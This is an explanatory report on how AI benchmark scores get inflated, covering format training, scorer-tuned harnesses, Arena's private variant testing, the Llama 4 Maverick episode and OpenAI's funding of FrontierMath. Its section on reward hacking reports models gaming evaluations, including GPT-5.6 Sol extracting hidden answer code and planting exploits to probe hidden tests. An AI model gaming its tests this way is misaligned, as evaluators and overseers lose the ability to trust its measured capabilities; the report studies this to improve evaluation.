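Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare the models for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to a statistically insignificant half a point on each test. Older models gained much more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already received similar training.

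The researchers also created the advantage artificially by giving copies of older models this kind of training. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, close to the difference between newer and older models. When the copies and the originals then both received the full extra training, the gap between them almost disappeared.

Another experiment tested whether question format, rather than memorised questions, explained the higher scores. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the evaluator usually checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had almost no advantage under this method, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Removing the list of options from MMLU shrank the newer models'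 lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorising MMLU's questions would not explain why newer models did better on rewritten questions from other tests, so it is more likely that they had become better at multiple choice.

Whether this counts as inflation depends on what the test is for. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, so a gain that comes from skill at the multiple-choice format is inflation. GSM8K is supposed to measure arithmetic reasoning, and a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may have become better at it. Its higher score may then be accurate, but it is not evidence that the developer has found a more efficient way to build models, since an older model trained on the same problems would do as well.

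A public description of a benchmark is usually enough for developers to prepare for its format. Collaboration matters more when the test is private, because one developer might learn the format months before its rivals. Benchmark authors can avoid this by giving all developers the same practice questions at the same time.

Giving each model the same extra training is a more complete remedy, but the evaluator must be able to train the models. Anyone can train a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public. Training a company's private model would require the company's help, so correcting for the developer's preparation in this way would require more collaboration.

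### Tuning the harness to the scorer

A developer that knows how the scorer works can raise a model's score without changing the model. The scorer that Zhang and colleagues used took the last number in a model's response as its answer. A model that solved a problem and then added a remark containing another number would be marked wrong. Telling the model to finish with its answer fixes this and makes the measurement more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found no major changes in their results when people re-marked some of the responses by hand. However, they had to raise the length limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens because it was cutting off some models' reasoning.

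The same knowledge can also gain a model points that it would not earn in real use. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, told models whether each submission was correct. A harness designed around that feedback would partly measure how well a model uses the scorer.

The developer gains this knowledge if the evaluator shares the scoring code or lets the developer configure the harness. But the developer may also be the first to notice that the scorer rejects correct answers, so withholding it altogether can leave such errors in place. As a compromise, the evaluator can let the developer help on one set of tasks and measure the model on another. METR makes its own adjustments this way. It chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. An adjustment that only works because of a quirk in one development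 task will not raise the test score much.

### Reward hacking by the model

Unlike the other routes, reward hacking does not require the developer to know anything about the test, because the model can find a flaw in it by itself while the test is running.

Reward hacking roughly doubled METR's first estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could handle. The model's successes initially pointed to a time horizon of about 13 hours at a 50% success rate. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of them by reward hacking, and disqualifying those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, as OpenAI reports in its playbook for outside evaluators.

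METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff also look for them by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs before anyone changes a score. This process requires detailed records of what the model did, but METR runs the tasks on its own systems and can keep the records itself, so it does not necessarily need the developer's help.

By June 2026 the problem had become too large to correct in this way. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

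| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The estimates are so far apart partly because METR has few very long tasks. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative ones. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to finish the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the cheating made METR more dependent on the developer's own results.

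METR notes that the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators can reduce the problem with clearer instructions and more secure scorers, and a developer's engineers could help them find loopholes before the test begins. Because those engineers would then know about the loopholes, it would be sensible to close them before any measurement that counts.

### What inflation does to a ranking

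Many people use benchmarks only to find out which model is best. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. To move up, a developer has to raise its scores by more than its rivals do, but on a benchmark with many tasks, it doesn't have to do so on every task.

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They used a method from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. They treated each task as a voter that ranks the models, and training on a task as bribing that voter to put the developer's model first.

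When a leaderboard uses average scores, a developer can easily calculate how many tasks it must train on to catch the leader. It starts with the tasks on which its model has the most room to improve and continues until the total gain covers the gap. For example, a model that averages 3 points less than the leader across 57 subjects needs 171 more points in total. If it can gain 40 points in each of its weakest subjects, five subjects are enough.

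Gordienko and colleagues compared this with three other ways of combining results: median score, pairwise majority and mean win rate. Under pairwise majority, the winner has to match or beat every rival on at least half the tasks. A model's mean win rate is the share of models it matches or beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. They applied all four methods to MMLU results for 22 models and to results for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the number of tasks that a typical model would need to train on.

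| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate because a large gain on one task can't make up for narrow losses on many others. Once a model is first on a task, extra points there don't raise its win rate. The difference also matters near the top of the MMLU table, where a developer has the most to gain. Under average scores, three of the 22 models, including the existing leader, could rank first by training on five subjects or fewer. Under mean win rate, only the existing leader could.

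These figures are based on the assumption that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and doesn't lower scores on other tasks. Real training on leaked items may work less well, so a developer would probably need more tasks than the table shows. Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest set of tasks is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. This offers little practical protection, since they solved the problem exactly for both leaderboards with standard software.

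Mean win rate also has a drawback: adding or removing one model can change the order of others. Partly for this reason, HELM, the evaluation project that supplied the MMLU results, switched from mean win rate to average scores for a newer leaderboard in 2025. To game the ranking, a developer needs the items for its chosen tasks and its rivals' scores, and a public leaderboard with public tasks provides both. If the evaluation author keeps some tasks private but shares them with one developer, that developer gains an advantage that the choice of ranking rule can limit but not remove.

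There is also evidence that rankings can remain stable after years of optimisation. By 2019, researchers had used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to compare image-recognition programs for almost a decade, and many worried that the programs had become fitted to its test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11% to 14% lower on the new images, but the programs ranked in almost the same order, and gains on the old images corresponded to larger gains on the new ones.

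Recht and colleagues concluded that repeated use of the old test set probably did not cause the fall. If it had, the programs that did best on the old images should have lost much of their lead on the new ones, and they did not. The new images may have been slightly harder. A lower score on new data alone therefore does not prove overfitting, which is why Zhang and colleagues took care to show that people found GSM1k no harder than GSM8K.

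This reassurance applies to language models when they have had similar preparation and the scorer is hard to exploit. The leading models' results on GSM1k fit that description. If all of them have practised multiple choice about equally, their MMLU scores may overstate their knowledge but still rank them correctly.

It applies less well when developers prepare differently. ImageNet researchers mostly trained on the same published images and kept the test images separate, whereas language-model developers each collect their own data and may pick up test items along with it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the same amount of computation, but that none of the three families was superior after equal extra training. GPT-5.6 Sol also looked for the answer key, which ImageNet programs had no way to do.

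A correct ranking is also of limited use to people who need to know how capable a model is. If a company adds safeguards once a model passes a certain score on a test of dangerous knowledge, a 10-point error can lead to the wrong decision even if every model is ranked correctly.

### Cheating and ordinary optimisation

Some of these practices are plainly dishonest, such as training on items the developer has promised not to use, or presenting the scores of several models as those of one. Others are accidents, as when a web crawl picks up a copy of a benchmark. Many are part of normal engineering. Developers have to choose between versions of a model somehow, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing the version with the best benchmark score can cause overfitting even if no test item appears in the training data.

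You can't determine from the score alone which of these happened. A drop of 8% on fresh questions could come from deliberate training on the test, careless filtering or a year of small decisions by engineers who all watched the same number. Branford and Kraft, harsh critics of the industry's use of benchmarks, concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare format training to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, held at an altitude of 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare. The researchers think trying to ban training on the test task would be as futile as trying to ban altitude training, because outsiders can't reliably detect it. They think evaluators should instead give every model the same preparation.

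The comparison with runners works for formats and general skills, which developers have good reasons to teach. It doesn't work for the test items themselves, because learning them doesn't improve the ability being tested. Rules and penalties against training on the items are worth having, because a developer can search its data for the items and remove them. But a promise not to train on the items still allows the developer to study them, see where its model fails and collect similar problems. To prevent that, an evaluation author has to restrict who sees the items as well as what they may do with them.

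## What does private testing do to a public leaderboard?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena's website write their own prompts and vote on the models' answers, so developers have no fixed set of questions to study in advance. Researchers launched it in 2023, and it became one of the best-known rankings of AI models. It was later renamed LMArena and is now a company called Arena, which earns revenue from developers whose models it ranks. Arena lets developers test models privately before release, so a developer can try many versions and publish only the best one's score.

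### From votes to ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types a prompt, and the site chooses two models to answer it, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie, or neither. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect the vote.

Ranking models by their average win rate would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model i a strength π and assumes that

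P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If model A is twice as strong as B, it should win two-thirds of their battles. If B is also twice as strong as C, A is four times as strong as C and should beat it 80% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, a 50-point lead 57%, and a 10-point lead just over 51%.

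Private testing lets a developer see several scores and publish the highest, but the leaderboard's method relies on an unbiased sample of each model's results. This is a bigger problem than the simplification of giving each model one number. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that those between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. When two answers are nearly the same, voters judge them on the few details that differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

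### The best of N variants

In a private test, Arena shows voters an unreleased model under an anonymous label and sends the developer the results. By late April 2025, it had run more than 300 such tests, compared with just over 400 evaluations of public models. Developers often finish training with several candidates that are good at different things, and votes from real users can help them choose.

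Suppose a developer tests N variants whose scores have a standard deviation of s points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will exceed the average by a predictable amount. The last two columns of the table give this amount in points for a small s and a large one.

| Variants tested (N) | Expected lead of the best score | If s = 5 | If s = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 3 | 15 |
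| 10 | 1.54s | 8 | 42 |
| 20 | 1.87s | 9 | 50 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 10 | 54 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 11 | 61 |

The first few variants make the most difference, since going from 20 to 50 adds only 0.38s. The value of s matters much more, and it was the main subject of a dispute in 2025.

### The count of private tests

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused Chatbot Arena of giving a few large developers an unfair advantage. They drew on 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

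To find the private models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. Google was second with 10, although Cohere Labs corrected its Google figures after publication, according to The Logic. The researchers found no private models from academic groups. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker, but the leaderboard's operators did not dispute the count for Meta in their published reply.

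Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests many variants with an average rating of 1200. Testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, which matches the table if s is about 27. An earlier version of the claim put the gain at 100 points or more, and a summary box in the revised paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants, which would require an s of about 65.

They also ran two small experiments on the real site. First they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. They then submitted two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is about twice its standard error, so luck alone is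 a less likely explanation.

### How much of the gain is luck?

LMArena's operators replied in a general response, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. In the note, they object that the simulation confused real differences in how much people like a model's variants with random error in the votes. They argue that helping a developer find the best variant is part of a benchmark's job. Only the random error inflates a score, they say, and it shrinks as votes accumulate. They simulated identical submissions using real Arena data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

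The distinction is sound, and the number of votes matters a great deal. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 12 points and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of 13 points (the square root of 12² + 5²), and the best of 20 variants should score about 24 points above the average. True differences account for 144/169 of the variance, so about 21 of those points are real and fewer than 4 are luck. With fewer votes, the error might be 16 points instead of 5. The best of 20 would then score 37 points above the average, but only about 13 of those points would be real.

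Later work has measured the luck independently. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, repeatedly resampled 4,676 Arena battles, in which models had a median of only 163 votes each. Picking the best of 27 equally good variants gained 45 points at that sample size. Messing projected that the gain would fall to 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median when a model launches on the live leaderboard. (Messing's salary came from MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, and he has accepted a job at Google DeepMind.)

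Messing's 10 points for 27 variants and the operators' 11 points for 50 both imply an s of about 5. The operators were therefore right that luck adds much less than 50 points to a score based on thousands of votes. If Singh and colleagues' larger figure is realistic, most of it must come from real differences between variants. But 10 points can change the order of closely ranked models. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so with only 1,000 votes per variant, luck would add about 18 points to the best of 27.

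Luck also inflates the top scores on leaderboards that have no private testing. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that the 79.2% shared by the top two models on SWE-bench Verified is overstated by 0.9 percentage points because it is the highest of 173 entries. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Readers can correct for this because they can see all the entries, but when a developer tests privately, readers don't know how many scores it discarded.

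Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being statistically convincing. That number depends on how similar the variants are. On a benchmark with fixed questions, related variants tend to get lucky on the same questions, so testing 27 of them may call for the same correction as testing only 5 to 19 independent ones. This reduction probably matters less on Arena, where each variant collects votes in its own battles. Yang and Chen also checked 394 gaps between neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found 391 too small to be convincing even without any hidden testing.

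### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Even if one variant really is much better than the others, its score misleads users when the developer releases a different one. Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a launch text, quoted by Willison, that advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that score put it above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then noticed that the ranked model was not the one people could download.

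In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected from developers. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and added the public version to the site. By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd, The Decoder reported, although the differences between many models were small.

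A few points of luck can't explain a fall that large. Meta had made a version that voters liked much better, but it advertised that version's score while releasing a different one. Meta did disclose that the scored version was experimental, though a reader could easily miss why that mattered. The operators defend private testing on the grounds that it helps people get models they prefer, but this defence only applies if the developer releases the model they preferred.

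### Unequal access to prompts and votes

Private tests also give developers data. Every battle sends a real user's prompt to two models, and a developer that runs its own model can record the prompts it receives. The number of prompts depends partly on how many variants the developer has on the site and how often they appear. Singh and colleagues found that models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while models from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%.

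The operators replied that they show the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. They also objected that the paper credited open models with only 8.8% of the data, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that make only their weights public. Together these make 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

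To find out whether Arena data is useful, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixes containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112% overall. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where scores fell slightly, from 66.5% for the first copy to 64.4% for the second and 65.9% for the third.

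The operators objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so a 112% gain there does not show a similar gain in live votes. The objection is fair, but there is now evidence from a live leaderboard too. In October 2026, Arena reported that training on 5 million of its own votes, combined with explicit scoring criteria, had lifted the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live text-to-image leaderboard. Image generators differ from chatbots, and the method used more than votes, but the result suggests that the vote data matters.

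Whether such a gain is an improvement depends on what people want the score to measure. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if private testing and data help developers satisfy millions of people's preferences. If the ranking is meant to measure what Arena's visitors like, training on their votes does make the model better. But many readers treat it as a measure of general ability, and the flat MMLU scores suggest they shouldn't. Goodhart's law applies even though Arena has no fixed set of questions to memorise. Past prompts also help predict future ones, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

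Retiring models can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, but the site's code listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation of four models, users gradually moved from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order because its old results no longer reflected what users were asking.

### The rules in 2026

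The operators denied favouring large companies. They said any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that they had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024. They also said they had helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But they promised to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear. Cohere's researchers say they learned of the practice only by asking the operators in late 2024.

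The table compares the recommendations of Singh and colleagues with the policy that Arena updated on 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score and forbid withdrawal | Developers get the results privately and can withdraw a model during the test |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Multiple variants allowed "subject to our system's constraints", with no stated cap |
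| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No quota |
| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena has therefore become more open about retiring models, but it has kept the parts of private testing that allow best-of-N selection and still shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models. The rules are stricter for public models. The developer can't stop a test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score at the end.

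Arena has also dealt with the problem that Maverick exposed. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use, except for models that developers preview on the site. The developer of a previewed model must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release, and make it public within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

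The main safeguard against lucky scores is a warning label. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, a score was "provisional" only if more than 10 models had been tested privately in parallel, and only until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena replaced this with a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before release. The new label covers more models, but the 2026 policy requires only "enough" fresh votes to remove it and gives no number.

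New votes reduce the effect of luck on a score, but they don't remove it if the private votes still count. A score that was 10 points too high after 3,000 private votes would still be about 6 points too high after another 2,000. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards either publish the number of candidates and how the developer chose them, or confirm the winner's score with independent data. On Arena, that would mean counting only the votes cast after release, which would remove the selection luck however many variants the developer had tried. Arena can recalculate scores this way, and in July 2026 it updated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards to include only votes from 1 July onwards.

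## What happened when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath?

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions, and it announced a record score before the public knew about the arrangement. No other developer had special access to FrontierMath, whereas Arena's operators say that any developer may test models privately on their site. Arguments about the FrontierMath case tend to mix up three questions: whether the two organisations disclosed enough, whether OpenAI's access inflated its score, and whether the test was sound.

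### The terms of the deal

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems, nearly all unpublished. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. The answer is often a whole number, so a computer can mark it without anyone reading a proof. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and earlier models could solve no more than 2% of them.

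The fullest public account of the contract is Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which the organisation published in January 2025, after the dispute had begun. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. The main terms were these:

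- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI gets the statements and solutions, except that Epoch AI keeps back the solutions to a planned set of 50 problems.
- Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch AI can't share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly.

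OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the problems, but The Decoder reports that this agreement was only verbal.

The right to publish meant OpenAI could not suppress a bad result. The ban on sharing gave OpenAI an advantage because no rival could study the problems or run the test privately.

### What the mathematicians and the public knew

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions.

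In January, a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the web forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Some might have refused to write problems for an AI company, or asked for different terms. The forum user bruce, who summarized the dispute, wrote that the mathematicians heard nothing after the secrecy ended on 20 December.

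Accounts differ on what the contract prevented Epoch AI from saying. Fortune (2025) reported that the associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented the organisation from disclosing the funding earlier. A few days later, Epoch AI said more narrowly that the contract had prevented it from publicly naming OpenAI, but that it could have told contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two accounts are compatible if Besiroglu meant OpenAI's funding in particular. But by the later account, Epoch AI could have told every contributor the most important fact before they wrote anything.

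OpenAI decided when the partnership could be made public. Epoch AI asked for permission to disclose it before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. Branford and Kraft write that the two companies had agreed to keep the partnership secret until o3's release. Epoch AI accepted a contract that allowed this, but its request before the launch suggests that it wanted to disclose the partnership sooner. Epoch AI does not blame the contract for its failure in December to explain OpenAI's ownership and access.

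The accounts of the held-out set also conflict. In the apology, Besiroglu referred to an "unseen-by-OpenAI" set of problems that allowed Epoch AI to verify results independently. At about the same time, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the set was still being developed, and the later clarification said it was being finalised. The set was therefore unfinished when OpenAI scored o3. "Unseen" was also misleading, because OpenAI would receive the statements of the set's 50 problems, but not the solutions.

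Disclosure was clearly inadequate, and Epoch AI has largely admitted this. Besiroglu said Epoch should have pushed harder for openness, particularly with the mathematicians. Epoch argues that a benchmark of this size needs substantial funding and that an industry sponsor makes the result more useful to the field. This is a reasonable argument for taking OpenAI's money, but it doesn't justify concealing the source.

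Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Its public disclosures are now much more specific. Its current results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. The wording still varies across its pages. *What is Epoch* describes the benchmark as "commissioned by OpenAI", while the project page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, calls it "supported by OpenAI". A reader who saw only "supported" would probably not guess that OpenAI had the answers.

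Epoch AI has also handled a later payment differently. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, its results page for the original problems, discloses that xAI paid for the evaluation of Grok 4 and provided computing credits. Epoch AI says it signed no non-disclosure agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. Grok 4 scored 2% on the hardest problems.

### Did OpenAI's access inflate o3's score?

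The most serious suspicion was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, but critics pointed out that it could also benefit without doing so. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that a developer able to run a hard test at any time can use the scores to decide which changes to keep, a process known as hill climbing. A private test that Epoch AI ran only on new releases would give the developer much less guidance. OpenAI was the only developer that could use FrontierMath for hill climbing.

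bruce quotes an OpenAI employee who denied both. The employee wrote that OpenAI "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3", and that it had not trained on the problems, on anything derived from or inspired by them, or on data aimed at the benchmark. The employee also said that OpenAI downloaded FrontierMath long after freezing the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce.

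If that is true, OpenAI could not have used the problems to train o3 or to choose between versions of it. The statement is specific enough that an OpenAI insider could contradict it, but outsiders can't check it without the company's records. It also covers only o1 and o3, and OpenAI still had the problems when it developed later models.

Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems. Branford and Kraft write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That seems too strong, because the contract left Epoch AI free to test OpenAI's models and publish whatever it found. But in December 2024 readers had only OpenAI's word for the score, and most didn't know the company had the answers.

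Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The model scored about 10%. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results had included a lower-bound score matching this figure, so the company had already disclosed that o3 could score much less than 25%.

Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's runs, suggested that the gap may have arisen because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed the model more computation, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI used a set of 180 problems from November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290 from February 2025.

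The difference in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180 problems, o3 would have scored only 16% on them. If o3 had also solved all ten problems that Epoch AI had made public, its score would have been about 22%.

More computation is a likelier explanation. Epoch AI tested o3 in April with a smaller token budget per problem, which it raised tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI demonstrated in December. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying the company had made the released version cheaper to run and "more useful in general".

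A smaller model, o3-mini, had shown a similar gap. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when told to use Python, but Epoch AI measured 11%. Glazer attributed OpenAI's result to far longer reasoning time than users could get, in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity.

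These explanations don't require cheating, but they mean the advertised scores were a poor guide to what users would get, as with Llama 4 Maverick. The April result also doesn't show whether access helped o3, because OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems. To find out, Epoch AI would need to compare o3's results on those problems with its results on the held-out ones.

### Problems OpenAI could and could not see

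Epoch AI has published comparisons of this kind for later OpenAI models. They cover the original 300 problems, now called Tiers 1–3, and an expansion of 50 problems called Tier 4, which OpenAI also funded. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, while Tier 4 is research-level. Epoch AI has made ten problems from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4 public, leaving 290 and 48 private.

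Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the terms of OpenAI's access. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, with the other 53 solutions held out. In Tier 4, it has the statements and solutions of 28 problems, while Epoch AI withholds both for the other 20. The Tier 4 terms therefore protect a larger share of the problems, and protect them better because the statements are withheld too.

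The table also uses Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5 Pro and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5.2 Pro. The GPT-5 Pro row counts problems the model solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where they are held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
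| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Epoch AI described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting". On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but Epoch AI found that neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference was statistically significant. Because Tiers 1–3 had only 53 held-out problems, the 10-point difference is compatible with anything from no inflation to 25 points of inflation.

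The comparison on Tiers 1–3 could also miss an advantage OpenAI gained from having the statements of the held-out problems. OpenAI could in principle solve these problems itself, hire mathematicians to solve them or collect similar ones for training. Any benefit would raise the scores on both groups and leave no gap between them. Tier 4 is a cleaner test, although even there Epoch AI has to send the problems to OpenAI's servers when it tests OpenAI's models.

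If the two groups of Tier 4 problems were equally difficult, a gap as unlikely as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The held-out problems may therefore have been easier or had fewer errors, and either could hide a modest benefit from access. The three Tier 4 results also aren't independent evidence, because the models tend to solve the same problems.

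Testing rival models on the same two groups of problems would help interpret OpenAI's gap. A rival has no access to either group, so any gap in its results would come from differences between the problems. If Google's and Anthropic's models also did 30 points better on the held-out part of Tier 4, OpenAI's results would look normal, but if they did 50 points better, OpenAI's smaller gap would be suspicious. The three posts report separate scores for the two groups only for OpenAI's models.

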